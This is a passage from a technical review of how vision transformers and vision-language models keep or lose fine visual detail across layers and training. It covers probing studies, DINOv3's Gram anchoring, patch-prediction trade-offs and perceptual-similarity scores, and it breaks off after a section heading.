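In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested an encoder's layers on tasks rather than on recovering pixels. The encoder, built at Meta, has 1.9 billion parameters in 50 layers and was trained to match images and videos to captions. The team froze its weights and took the patch tokens from one layer at a time.

One task was to track an object through a video, given its outline in the first frame. The method finds the object in later frames by matching patches whose vectors are most similar. The matching involves no training, so it works only if the raw vectors already encode what is where. For depth, by contrast, the researchers trained a decoder to estimate how far away each part of the scene is.

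| Encoder | Tracking: best layer | Tracking score, best → last layer | Depth: best layer | Depth error, best → last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 32 of 50 | 56.8 → 42.8 | 39 of 50 | 0.249 → 0.309 |
| SigLIP 2 | 15 of 27 | 51.4 → 45.3 | 25 of 27 | 0.306 → 0.329 |
| AIMv2 (trained on captioning) | 13 of 24 | 54.7 → 29.3 | 16 of 24 | 0.311 → 0.326 |
| DINOv2 | 40 of 40 | 58.5 → 58.5 | 27 of 40 | 0.279 → 0.290 |
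| Perception Encoder, retuned | 50 of 50 | 61.5 → 61.5 | 46 of 50 | 0.262 → 0.275 |

Object detection in Perception Encoder, like depth, worked best around layer 40. To find out why tracking peaked so much earlier, Bolya and colleagues looked at which patches attend to which. Up to layer 32, each patch attends mainly to nearby patches. At layer 33, a few background patches become "global" tokens that every other patch attends to, and the remaining 18 layers process information about the whole image. Tracking compares individual patches, so it can't use the information in the global tokens, while tasks with a trained decoder can.

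Some of the fall in tracking may reflect a weak readout. Similarity between vectors depends on all their content, so if the late layers add the same global content to many patches, that content can mask the detail without erasing it. The increase in depth error is harder to explain this way, because a trained decoder can learn to ignore irrelevant content.

The table also doesn't fit the idea that all kinds of detail fade together in later layers. In SigLIP 2, scene depth is easiest to read at layer 25 of 27, close to where PSNR is lowest. DINOv2, whose training rewards information about individual patches, tracks best at its last layer, but its performance at reading text in images peaks in the middle layers and then drops sharply. Bolya and colleagues observe that these late drops are smaller when a task is closer to what the encoder trained on. This suggests that the last layers specialise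 in the training objective, whatever its level of abstraction, which fits the recipe view better than a fixed trade-off between detail and abstraction.

They then tried to move the detail to the output by training the last layer of a copy to reproduce the original encoder's features from layer 41, with 75% of the image hidden from the copy. This alone worked well at the last layer for detection, depth and segmentation, but not for tracking. Adding a second teacher, the segmentation model SAM 2.1, produced the retuned encoder in the table, which tracks better at its last layer than the original did at any layer.

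The result with layer 41 alone is more informative because the second teacher brought in outside knowledge. The encoder had computed the layer 41 features itself, and its last layer could hold them without becoming wider. However, layer 41 is late in the network, so the experiment provides little evidence about pixel detail that had faded before that layer.

### What averaging hides

Kargin, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *SpaRRTa*, tested for spatial relations between objects, which fall between low-level position and abstract meaning. They used a game engine to render scenes with, for example, a car and a tree, and trained probes to tell whether the tree was to the left of the car, to its right, in front of it or behind it. In a harder version, the probe had to answer from the viewpoint of a person standing in the scene.

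Kargin and colleagues probed each layer of two 24-layer encoders, DINOv2 and VGGT. VGGT starts from DINOv2's weights and trains further on 3D data such as depth and camera positions. The probes' accuracy peaked at layers 18 and 20, although the drop by the final layer was "relatively minor". The researchers think the last layers discard some geometry because recognising a dog shouldn't depend on where the dog is. But such a small drop could equally mean that the geometry had become slightly harder to read.

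Changing the probe made a much larger difference than changing the layer. Kargin and colleagues compared three probes on the final layer. The simplest averages all the patch tokens and applies a linear classifier. Another learns how much weight to give each patch before averaging. The most flexible learns four sets of weights, so it can weight the car and the tree separately. The table gives each probe's accuracy at identifying the camera's viewpoint, averaged over five environments. Guessing would score about 25%. MAE is an encoder trained to reconstruct hidden pixels.

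| Encoder | Plain average | One set of weights | Four sets of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 69.7% | 86.5% | 95.2% |
| VGGT | 56.0% | 87.9% | 96.2% |
| MAE | 59.9% | 84.9% | 92.6% |
| CLIP | 41.3% | 59.5% | 63.5% |

A plain average is a poor way to read positions. If $h_1, \dots, h_N$ are the patch tokens, their average is

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i,$$

which stays the same if the tokens swap places. The average therefore reveals where the tree is only to the extent that each token also records its own position.

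VGGT scores slightly higher than DINOv2 with the more flexible probes but clearly lower with the plain average, which could wrongly suggest that 3D training had damaged its spatial information. A linear probe can therefore reverse a comparison between encoders as well as underestimate them all. Probe size doesn't explain the improvement, because learning one set of weights produced most of it while adding only 769 parameters to the plain average's 4,612.

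CLIP is the most likely case of a real loss here, since even the most flexible probe reached only 63.5%. But Kargin and colleagues did not test CLIP's earlier layers, so the relations may have weakened in later layers or may never have been easy to read.

### Image tokens inside a language model

Many systems pass an image encoder's output to a language model, which answers questions about the image. Abstract features survive this step well. When Tong and colleagues trained a multimodal model on SigLIP 2's features, a linear probe could recover the object's class throughout the model, slightly more accurately than from the encoder's output. They measured only classification within the model, so their result doesn't show whether low-level detail also survived.

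In such a vision-language model, a small network converts the encoder's patch tokens into vectors that the language model can process alongside words. At each layer, the language model computes a key and a value from each image token. A word in the question has a query, which the model compares with the keys to get a weight $a_i$ for each image token. The word then receives

$$\sum_i a_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the value of image token $i$. Detail in a value reaches the answer only if some word gives that token enough weight. The image normally comes before the question, and tokens can draw only on earlier ones, so the values don't depend on what the question asks.

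In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) probed these values in LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter model. In one segmentation test, they trained a linear classifier on five examples to separate an object from its background. They report that segmentation improved gradually over the first two-thirds of the layers, with a peak at layers 14 and 15, and then dropped steeply. Performance at matching the same point across two images peaked earlier. They suspect that the later layers shift to producing text.

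The late drop in segmentation information doesn't necessarily harm the answer. A word attends to the image at every layer, so it can use the image's values at layer 14, where that information peaks.

The best values also did better than the tokens that entered the language model on all six of the researchers' tasks. The language model can't have added information about the image, so it must have made it easier to read. ("Best" means the highest score among all the layers and attention heads, which flatters the result a little.)

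LLaVA-OneVision's developers had fine-tuned its SigLIP encoder along with the rest of the system, and the fine-tuned version did worse than the original SigLIP on all six tasks. For example, semantic segmentation fell from 59.1 to 51.1. The comparison includes the small network that converts the tokens, so the encoder may not be responsible for the whole decline. On three of the six tasks, the language model's best values were better than the original SigLIP's.

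Liu and colleagues compared what the values contain with what the model answers by using the same questions for both. In one set, the task was to pick which of two pictures has the same art style as a third. The model answered 53.8% correctly, barely better than guessing. Averaging the values for each picture and choosing the one whose average was more similar to the third picture's gave the right answer 81.1% of the time. Averaging probably works here because style, unlike position, is spread over the whole picture.

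In 33.3% of the questions, the values pointed to the right picture but the model chose the wrong one. This overstates how much information the model left unused, because a coin toss would also be right on half of the questions the model missed, or 23.1% of all questions. The gap in overall accuracy is better evidence that the model had information about style that its answers didn't use.

Some of what the model does read hurts its performance. Certain image keys in the late layers are nearly the same for every picture. When Liu and colleagues stopped the text from attending to them in the last ten layers, the model's score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't there, rose from 78.1 to 81.2. Blocking the equivalent keys in the early layers made performance much worse.

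### Details without names

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLMs Need Words* that vision-language models neglect visual detail because they turn what they see into words wherever they can and compare the words instead of the images. A model can match a bicycle pedal in two photographs because it has the word "pedal", but it has more trouble matching the joint between two tubes of the frame, which has no common name.

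The researchers tested this with multiple-choice questions. A model sees a marked point or shape in one image and has to find its match among four options in another, so guessing would score 25%. They asked the model to answer directly in one test and to reason step by step before answering in another. They also tested the model without using its answers, by comparing the internal vectors of the marked item and the four options at each layer, and reported the result from the best layer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-2B, one of Alibaba's smaller models.

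| Item to match | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer | Internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts with names | 36.6% | 57.4% | 68.7% |
| Object parts without names | 32.4% | 42.2% | 60.2% |
| Familiar shapes, such as stars | 54.1% | 97.3% | 100% |
| Random squiggles | 29.0% | 27.3% | 74.2% |

Reasoning in words helped most when the item had a name. It did not help with the squiggles here, and it reduced the larger Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on them from 57.1% to 37.7%. The model's written reasoning contained made-up descriptions of the squiggles, which led to wrong answers.

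Names can't explain the whole difference, because the internal vectors also did worse on unnamed items. Squiggles may look more alike than stars and circles do. The smallest InternVL model was an exception to the pattern, with a larger gap between internal vectors and answers for named object parts than for unnamed ones.

The researchers' next experiment addresses most of this objection by keeping the squiggles the same and giving them names. They taught Qwen3-VL-2B an arbitrary name for each squiggle, using tasks that never required comparing two images. Accuracy at matching squiggles then rose from 29.0% to 86.0% with the names of ordinary objects, such as "cup", and to 62.8% with random strings of characters. In its reasoning, the model now labeled both shapes "brick" and chose that option.

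But the model didn't need names to match shapes. Shahgir and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy directly on the matching task, with 1,000 pairs of images. It then matched new squiggles of similar complexity 98.7% of the time. On simple mazes, a kind of shape it had never trained on, its accuracy rose from 36.8% to 99.0%. If it had only memorised labels for its training shapes, it should have failed on the mazes. Accuracy fell to about 60% on the most complex squiggles and mazes.

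This is strong evidence that the architecture can use visual detail it has no word for. It is weaker evidence that all the detail was there from the start, since fine-tuning changes a model's weights and can lead it to compute new features. The original internal vectors supported only 74.2% accuracy in the researchers' comparison. The rest of the detail may have been present but hard to read, or fine-tuning may have created it.

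### Directions that get in the way

Words may also interfere with how easily a probe can read the image tokens. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, argue that vision-language models push image tokens too close to text, so that patterns from language overshadow what the image shows. They took vectors for a large set of captions and found the directions $k_1, \dots, k_r$ along which the captions varied most. They then removed those directions from each image token $h$:

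$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{r} \big((h-m)\cdot k_i\big)\,k_i,$$

where $m$ is the average caption vector. Linear probes for 80 kinds of object then became more accurate at every layer of the language model.

Removing directions can't add information about the image. It can't even improve the best possible linear probe, because for any weights $w$,

$$w\cdot h' = \Big(w - \sum_{i=1}^{r}(w\cdot k_i)\,k_i\Big)\cdot h + \text{constant}.$$

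Any linear probe on the cleaned tokens therefore has an equivalent on the original ones, so the improvement must come from how the researchers trained the probes. They used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and a limited number of examples, so large but irrelevant variation could keep training from finding the best probe. A property can get a low score even when it is linearly decodable.

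The change also had a modest effect on the models' answers. The POPE score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 87.3 to 88.4. Saini and colleagues also looked at pictures of dining tables without the people, cups or bottles that often accompany them. After the change, the model falsely reported such objects less than half as often on average. They describe the benefit as recovering fine-grained visual detail, but their probes tested object categories, which are abstract features. Whether colour or exact position also becomes easier to read is an open question.

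### When the decoder guesses

It's possible to read too little out of a representation, but a powerful decoder can also make it seem to contain more detail than it does. Suppose 90% of the lawns in a decoder's training images are green, and the encoder's features record that there is a lawn but not its colour. A decoder that always paints the lawn green will be right nine times out of ten. A decoder trained to generate realistic images could also add crisp blades of grass that weren't in the photograph.

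PSNR detects some of this, since invented blades in the wrong places increase the error, but it doesn't detect a guess that happens to be right. Comparing two versions of the same photograph, one with a green lawn and one with a brown lawn, would. If the features are the same for both, the decoder has to produce the same colour for both and can be right about only one, so it scores 50% over such pairs however much it has learned about lawns.

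Simpler probes need controls too. In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) gave language models code that draws shapes and trained probes to recover how many shapes of each kind the code would produce. The probes did far better than ones trained on a randomly initialised model, so the trained models clearly represented something relevant. But the probes did about equally well on models with and without training on images. Without that second comparison, their success could have been mistaken for a benefit of visual training.

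### A test that would separate loss from poor readout

A decisive test would start with many pairs of images that differ in one detail, such as the colour of a lawn or a two-pixel shift in a cup's position. A game engine like the one Kargin and colleagues used could produce them. The researchers would freeze the encoder, round its features to a fixed precision, and train probes on all the patch tokens at each layer to recover the detail. Without rounding, a tiny numerical difference would count as surviving detail, because two different images almost never produce exactly the same features.

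Let $A_\ell(c,n)$ be the accuracy on new pairs of a probe with capacity $c$, trained on $n$ examples from layer $\ell$. The quantity to watch is the gap between an early layer $e$ and the last layer $L$,

$$A_e(c,n) - A_L(c,n),$$

as $c$ and $n$ grow. If the gap closes, the last layer still holds the detail and only makes it harder to read. If the gap levels off while the early layer's accuracy stays high, the detail is lost for practical purposes, although a cleverer probe might still find it. Stopping too soon would favour the verdict of loss. In Kargin and colleagues' harder task, the probes were still improving substantially as they received more training images.

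For a vision-language model, the researchers would next fine-tune only the language model on questions about the detail, keeping the encoder frozen so that fine-tuning could not add detail to its output. If the answers became as accurate as the best probe on the encoder's last layer, the original model had the detail available but had not learned to use it. To confirm that the answers depend on the detail, the researchers could copy the image tokens for the lawn from the green version of the image into the brown one and see whether the answer changes.

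Yan and colleagues' test with a random patch embedding can't replace this one, because it changed the input to the frozen layers, not how well a probe could read the usual features. If the last layer of an existing encoder turned out to have lost the detail, its training could still be the cause. To find out, researchers would have to retrain the encoder at the same width, as Bolya and colleagues did, and check whether the detail came back without a drop in classification accuracy.

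## Do larger models and longer training remove the cost?

In DINOv3, Meta's much larger successor to DINOv2, the features for dense tasks got worse as training went on. Scale should have helped if semantic encoders lose detail because they lack capacity, or if small networks simply learn the easy abstract features first and would eventually learn the finer ones with longer training.

### Dense scores fall while classification improves

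In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer with 6.7 billion parameters, about six times as many as the largest DINOv2. They planned to train it for as long as its scores kept improving, and ran a million steps of 4,096 images each. The image-level part of the objective trained the model to match class tokens across different views of an image, and the patch-level part trained it to predict a teacher network's output for hidden patches.

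During training, the team fitted a linear classifier to the class token to measure accuracy on ImageNet. They also fitted a linear layer to the patch tokens to measure segmentation, scored by how much the predicted regions overlapped the true ones. Classification accuracy rose throughout. Segmentation peaked after roughly 200,000 steps and then declined, both in the 6.7-billion-parameter model and in a smaller one with about a billion parameters. In the larger model, it ended below its early level.

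Siméoni and colleagues report the problem in long training runs of models with more than about 300 million parameters. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, found it far more widely. In all sixteen training methods they examined, segmentation was worse at the last checkpoint than at the best one. The original DINO's score fell by 4.0% even when they trained and tested it on the same set of photographs, so a mismatch between training and test images can't be the whole explanation.

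Dai and colleagues trace the decline to a different fault in each of two methods. In MoCo v3, the patch vectors came to vary along fewer dimensions, while in DINO, patches showing different categories became harder to separate. They combined both properties into a score that needs no labels, and choosing checkpoints by this score improved segmentation by 3.0% on average.

In the DINO result, the abstract features of the whole image improved while it became harder to read what each patch shows. What a patch shows is also an abstract feature, so the result complicates the idea that training exchanges detail for abstraction. A falling segmentation score therefore doesn't show whether the model has also lost information about colour or texture.

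### Patches that resemble the whole image

Siméoni and colleagues mapped the similarity between a chosen patch and all the others in an image at different points in DINOv3's training. The maps were smooth and well localised at 200,000 steps, but by 600,000 many irrelevant patches had become similar to the chosen one. The patch tokens had also grown more similar to the class token, which suggests that they held more information about the whole image and less about their own position.

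Attention offers one route for this, since it lets patches read from the class token. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, analyse a simplified network in which the class token $h_C$ doubles at each layer and patch $i$ updates as

$$h_i' = h_i + a_{iC}h_C + \sum_j a_{ij}h_j, \qquad a_{iC} + \sum_j a_{ij} = 1.$$

Subtracting the new class token, $2h_C$, gives

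$$h_i' - h_C' = (h_i-h_C) + \sum_j a_{ij}(h_j-h_C).$$

Suppose every patch gives the class token an attention weight of at least $\varepsilon$ in each layer. The other weights then add up to at most $1-\varepsilon$, so the largest difference between a patch and the class token grows by a factor of at most $2-\varepsilon$, while the class token grows by a factor of 2. Relative to the class token, the difference shrinks to at most $1-\varepsilon/2$ of its previous size. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, at most 29% remains after 24 layers and 13% after 40. These percentages aren't predictions, because real transformers do much more in each layer. But they show why extra depth doesn't necessarily protect local information.

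Ma and colleagues also studied a trained 24-layer DINOv2, focusing on background patches that received more attention from the class token than any object patch did. These background patches attended heavily to the class token, with a peak attention weight of 0.40 at layer 15, and their vectors began to grow sharply in length about two layers later. When the researchers blocked patches from attending to the class token, the average length of these vectors fell from 523 to 124, while the average for object patches fell only from 57 to 51. This change also improved performance on several dense tasks without retraining.

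This is good evidence that the class token contaminates patches in DINOv2, but DINOv3's problem looked somewhat different. DINOv3 has register tokens, which are extra vectors that give the network somewhere else to keep global information. The lengths of its patch vectors also stayed stable, even as the similarities between them deteriorated.

Su (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, changed the attention rule during training instead. Ordinary attention gives every token at least a little weight. Su's version turns a score $z_i$ into the weight

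$$\left[\max\left(0,\frac{z_i-\tau}{2}\right)\right]^2,$$

where $\tau$ makes the weights add up to 1, so a patch can ignore irrelevant tokens completely. In a small model trained for 200 passes through ImageNet, segmentation on the VOC dataset rose from 42.80 to 48.78, and ImageNet accuracy rose slightly, from 69.50% to 70.06%. Separate processing for class and patch tokens, an approach from *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026), reached 46.22 in Su's comparison.

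Su's model improved on both measures, so the standard attention rule had been lowering performance unnecessarily at that size. Su did not test larger models, longer training or repeated runs.

### Gram anchoring

Siméoni and colleagues kept the architecture and added an objective, Gram anchoring, that preserves the relations between patches. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each patch token, scaled to length 1. Its Gram matrix is

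$$G = XX^\top, \qquad G_{ij}=x_i^\top x_j,$$

so each entry is the cosine similarity between two patches. A 256-by-256-pixel image with 16-pixel patches has 256 patches, and its Gram matrix has 65,536 entries.

An earlier checkpoint with good dense features serves as the Gram teacher. With $X_S$ for the tokens of the model in training and $X_G$ for the Gram teacher's, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_SX_S^\top - X_GX_G^\top\rVert_F^2
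= \sum_{i,j}\left(G^S_{ij}-G^G_{ij}\right)^2.$$

Holding the features themselves in place would have stopped the model from improving them. The Gram loss leaves them free to move together. If a matrix $R$ rotates every token in the same way, then $RR^\top = I$ and

$$(XR)(XR)^\top = XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top,$$

so the loss doesn't change. It rises only when the similarities between patches change.

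The loss protects some kinds of detail better than others. The matrix can record the contrast between a white dog and a green lawn. But a photograph with a brown lawn could produce the same matrix if the similarities within it were the same. Gram anchoring therefore doesn't directly reward a model for recording the lawn's colour.

For efficiency, the team added the loss only after a million steps, when the dense features had already badly deteriorated. Dense scores improved markedly within 10,000 steps of adding it. Every 10,000 steps, the team replaced the Gram teacher with the current main teacher. In another version, the Gram teacher processed each image at twice the usual resolution. The team then shrank its feature map to the normal size, which smoothed out irregular patches.

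| Version | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20K segmentation (higher is better) | NYU depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Gram anchoring | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Gram teacher at normal resolution | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| Gram teacher at double resolution | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |

These Gram teachers came from step 200,000. One from step 100,000 did about as well, but one from step 1,000,000 did worse because its patch relations had already decayed.

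Segmentation scores rose by 5.4 points, while classification accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The model evidently had enough capacity for both good image-level features and consistent patch features, but ordinary training had failed to keep the patch features consistent. It is less clear whether the model could also represent fine texture, because segmentation gives every patch of a building the same label, whether it shows a window or a wall.

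Long training doesn't always cause the decline, either. Siméoni and colleagues trained smaller models, of up to 0.8 billion parameters, to imitate the finished DINOv3. They also ran this training for a million steps, but they saw no decline in patch consistency and left out the Gram loss. The teacher was fixed, whereas in the original run it was a running average of the student, so faults could pass back and forth between the two. The fixed teacher may explain the difference, although the students were also smaller and learned from a model with repaired features.

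Gram anchoring had a weaker effect in *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026), which trained an encoder of about 1.1 billion parameters on microscope images of tissue for 450,000 steps and then for 20,000 more with the Gram loss. An index of robustness to differences between hospitals rose from 0.881 to 0.892, and one of two segmentation tasks improved while the other stayed the same. But the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity fell from 0.414 to 0.404, and the researchers call the overall effect a redistribution of performance. They didn't train a comparison model for the extra 20,000 steps without the Gram loss, so some of these small changes may come from the extra training.

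### The same model with and without patch prediction

DINOv3 changed model size, data and training length together, and its dense scores combine several abilities. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of iBOT, the patch-prediction objective used in DINOv2 and DINOv3. They trained vision transformers of four sizes for 300 passes over ImageNet-1K, a set of about 1.3 million photographs. At each size, they trained one model with only the image-level DINO objective and another with both DINO and iBOT.

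For each patch hidden from the student, the teacher produces a probability distribution $q$ over 131,072 learned categories. The student produces its own distribution $p$, and training minimises

$$H(q,p) = -\sum_k q_k\log p_k,$$

averaged over the hidden patches. The objective is local because each patch has its own target, but the target is not made of pixels. If the teacher assigns a window and the wall beside it to the same categories, the student can succeed without telling them apart.

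The table shows each score without iBOT and then with it. The tracking test, DAVIS, relies on matching similar patches between video frames.

| Model | Layers | Numbers per token | ImageNet accuracy (%) | VOC segmentation | DAVIS tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 12 | 384 | 70.88 → 71.27 | 53.13 → 56.02 | 60.1 → 59.3 |
| ViT-B | 12 | 768 | 76.36 → 76.97 | 65.61 → 67.88 | 61.8 → 55.5 |
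| ViT-L | 24 | 1,024 | 79.36 → 80.44 | 71.93 → 79.63 | 62.9 → 63.1 |
| ViT-H | 32 | 1,280 | 74.45 → 78.11 | 72.88 → 81.95 | 62.2 → 62.6 |

Patch prediction (iBOT) improved classification and segmentation at every size. It made tracking worse in the two smaller models and slightly better in the two larger ones. Size alone had little effect on tracking. The four models trained without patch prediction all scored between 60.1 and 62.9, while their segmentation scores rose by almost 20 points.

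Scores on some other tests that depend on particular visual details did not recover with model size. iBOT lowered the three smaller models' scores for finding photographs of the same Oxford landmark and left the largest model's score almost unchanged. Only ViT-L improved at finding altered copies of a photograph. These results could reflect missing visual detail or a poor format for comparing patches, so Weng and colleagues designed a diagnostic for each possibility.

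### Recoverable appearance

Their first diagnostic measures how well a linear probe can recover a patch's appearance from its token. They describe each patch with 122 numbers in six groups: average colour, the distribution of colour values, the directions of edges, the strength of coarse and fine variation, local texture patterns, and the main components of the raw pixels. They fitted the probe on 10,000 images and tested it on another 10,000, with 196 patches per image.

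The score for each number is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_j(\hat{y}_j-y_j)^2}{\sum_j(y_j-\bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_j$ is the true value for patch $j$, $\hat{y}_j$ the probe's prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average every time scores 0. As a check, Weng and colleagues also probed two encoders trained to reconstruct pixels. Both scored well on average colour and raw pixels even in their deep layers, as they should if the diagnostic works.

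In ViT-S and ViT-B, adding iBOT left appearance largely intact, and average colour and edge directions became somewhat easier to recover from the last layer. In ViT-L and ViT-H, iBOT made a few properties easier to recover from shallow or middle layers, but all six groups became harder to recover from the last layer. The losses were especially large for edges and texture in ViT-H.

Patch prediction made appearance harder to read in ViT-H but not in ViT-S, which limited capacity does not easily explain. ViT-H has 1,280 numbers for each patch, more than the patch's 768 colour values, while ViT-S has only 384. The larger models may have processed the patches further towards the learned targets because they have more layers. Weng and colleagues did not test that explanation, and a nonlinear probe might still recover the detail.

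### Spatial matching

The other diagnostic tests whether a patch can find its place in the original image. Weng and colleagues cut crops out of photographs, each covering about a tenth of the area, and enlarged them to the encoder's normal input size. If $u_i$ is a token from the crop and $v_j$ a token from the full photograph, both scaled to length 1, the best match for patch $i$ is

$$m(i)=\arg\max_j u_i^\top v_j.$$

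Patch-matching accuracy is the share of crop patches whose best match lies anywhere inside the region the crop came from. Random matching would score about 10%. The team also measured how well the strongest matches covered that region, and whether the matches were consistent with a single position for the crop.

With iBOT, patch-matching accuracy at the last layer fell by 11.8 percentage points in ViT-S and 16.9 in ViT-B, but rose by 3.3 in ViT-L and 4.0 in ViT-H. The other matching measures mostly moved the same way, although a few got slightly worse in the larger models. ViT-L's advantage in patch matching disappeared when the crop covered half the photograph.

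So the smaller models kept appearance and lost matching, while the larger ones improved at matching and lost some access to appearance. It may seem odd that a model can record how two patches differ and still fail to match them. Suppose two patches of a building have the tokens $(s,1)$ for brick and $(s,-1)$ for window, where $s$ represents "building". Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{s^2-1}{s^2+1}.$$

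When $s=1$, the similarity is 0 and the patches are easy to tell apart. When $s=10$, it is about 0.98, so a small change from cropping could lead to the wrong match. A linear probe can read the second number perfectly in both cases.

The reverse can also happen. A token might identify a patch as the upper corner of a particular window, which is enough to match it, without recording the exact colour of the paint.

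Training length also affected the smaller and larger models differently. In ViT-S and ViT-B, last-layer matching peaked early and then declined with iBOT, while without iBOT it generally improved or levelled off. The larger models showed no such sustained decline in matching, but their loss of recoverable appearance developed during training and remained at the end.

### What the choice of anchor preserves

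Weng and colleagues then added Gram anchoring to the iBOT versions of ViT-B and ViT-L for the last 40 of the 300 passes. They took the first Gram teacher from pass 250 of either the same iBOT run or the matching run without iBOT. In both versions, they replaced it with the current model's own teacher at passes 270, 280 and 290, so the versions differed only in their first Gram teacher.

| ViT-B model | Patch-matching accuracy (%) | DAVIS tracking |
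|---|---|---|
| With iBOT, no Gram anchoring | 24.8 | 55.5 |
| Initial Gram teacher trained with iBOT | 30.1 | 57.6 |
| Initial Gram teacher trained without iBOT | 40.8 | 61.4 |

ViT-B without iBOT scored about 41.7% on patch matching, so changing the objective late in training to use the anchor trained without iBOT restored nearly all of the lost score. Patch prediction therefore didn't have to weaken matching at this size. Segmentation and object detection changed relatively little. Recoverable appearance, which iBOT had hardly affected in ViT-B, showed only small and mixed changes.

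The results were different for ViT-L. The anchor trained with iBOT changed the appearance measures very little. The anchor trained without iBOT made all six groups of appearance measures easier to recover from the last layer, but none became as easy to recover as in the model without iBOT. This second anchor also lowered patch-matching accuracy and some segmentation and detection scores, although tracking improved.

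Weng and colleagues suggest that an anchor passes on whatever its teacher does well. The model without iBOT was better at matching in ViT-B, and its deep layers held more accessible appearance information in ViT-L. Their suggestion fits the pattern but remains a hypothesis. The Gram loss compares patches only within one view of an image, so it doesn't ensure that an object has similar tokens in a crop and in the full photograph.

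### Why the cost is neither constant nor cured by scale

Scale did not remove the cost. In the larger models, matching improved, or at least stopped getting worse, but appearance became harder to recover, a problem the smaller models did not have. Someone who looked only at tracking scores or similarity maps would have concluded that ViT-L had solved ViT-B's problem.

The results don't fit a fixed trade-off between abstract features and local information either. ViT-B gained 0.60 points of ImageNet accuracy from patch prediction and lost 16.9 points of patch matching. ViT-H gained 3.65 points, about six times as much, and its matching improved. If the trade-off were fixed, ViT-H should have lost more patch matching than ViT-B.

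The results from the four pairs of models are compatible with the view that some local property always gets worse and that size only changes which one, but all four pairs use the same training recipe. Weng and colleagues kept the weight of the iBOT objective at 1 throughout and say that their results don't show an unavoidable consequence of patch prediction. The repair of ViT-B and the results from Su's small model suggest that at least part of the loss of detail depends on the recipe. For ViT-L, nobody has yet shown a repair that restores appearance and preserves everything else.

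The comparison between sizes is also less reliable than the comparison within each pair, because the larger models had a higher rate of drop-path, a technique that randomly skips layers during training, and ViT-H used half the batch size of the others. ViT-H's accuracy was below ViT-L's with or without iBOT, so it may not have benefited fully from its larger size. Each configuration had only one training run. Turning on iBOT also meant hiding patches from the student, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of hiding them from that of predicting them.

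### What larger runs would decide

Weng and colleagues trained each model for 300 passes over ImageNet-1K, or about 380 million images counting repeats. Both the dataset and the amount of training are small by current standards. DINOv3 had processed about 820 million images when its segmentation score peaked, and 4.1 billion by the end of its first million steps. ViT-L and ViT-H might therefore have kept matching well only because their training stopped before a decline began. More varied data might also have led them to keep more recoverable information about appearance.

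To find out, researchers would need to train pairs of models with and without iBOT on a much larger dataset for DINOv3's million steps. They would have to keep drop-path and batch size the same across model sizes, repeat at least some runs, and apply both diagnostics to checkpoints throughout training. If matching in the larger models fell as it did in ViT-B, greater size would only have delayed the decline. If matching stayed high while appearance continued to fade, the different costs that Weng and colleagues found would hold at scale too.

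Researchers would also need to use nonlinear probes to check the apparent loss of appearance information, in case the detail is still there in a form that linear probes miss. They could then vary the weight of the iBOT loss, or add a small pixel-reconstruction objective, to see whether ViT-H can recover texture at the same token width without losing classification or matching accuracy.

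## What comparisons across hundreds of vision models show

Weng and colleagues trained their models in matched pairs, so they could link each change to patch prediction, but four pairs are too few to show how common such losses are. Other researchers have scored hundreds of networks on several measures to see which scores rise and fall together.

Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, compared 722 networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues had used early classifiers, such as AlexNet, to match human judgments of visual similarity. Classifiers had since become much more accurate, but Kumar and colleagues found that their features had mostly become worse at matching these judgments.

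### The perceptual score

The human judgments came from BAPPS, the dataset that Muttenthaler and colleagues later used to check AligNet. In each trial, a person sees an original patch $x$ and two distorted copies, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and picks the one that looks closer to the original. The patches are only 64 by 64 pixels, so people attend more to local distortions than to what the picture shows.

To get a network's answer, researchers compare its features for the original and for each copy:

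$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{H_\ell W_\ell}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert y^{\ell}_{hw}-y^{\ell}_{0,hw}\right\rVert^2,$$

where $y^{\ell}_{hw}$ and $y^{\ell}_{0,hw}$ are the feature vectors of the two patches at position $(h,w)$ in layer $\ell$, scaled to length 1, and $H_\ell$ and $W_\ell$ are the layer's height and width. The copy at the smaller distance counts as the network's choice. If $p$ is the share of people who picked $x_1$, the network earns $p$ for choosing $x_1$ and $1-p$ for choosing $x_0$. The perceptual score is the average over all trials, times 100. If four out of five people pick $x_1$, for example, a network that agrees with them earns 0.8 and one that disagrees earns 0.2.

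People score 73.9, which Kumar and colleagues call the human upper bound. A network can exceed it by always choosing the majority's answer, which individual people don't do. In the example, a person who picks $x_1$ with probability 0.8 scores $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$ on average, compared with 0.8 for always choosing $x_1$. In a simulation by Kumar and colleagues, the best possible score was about 80.

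Real networks cover a much narrower range. An untrained network scores 64.3 and AlexNet scores 68.9. *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* (2025) reports that PSNR scores 62.9 on the same test.

### Better classifiers, lower scores

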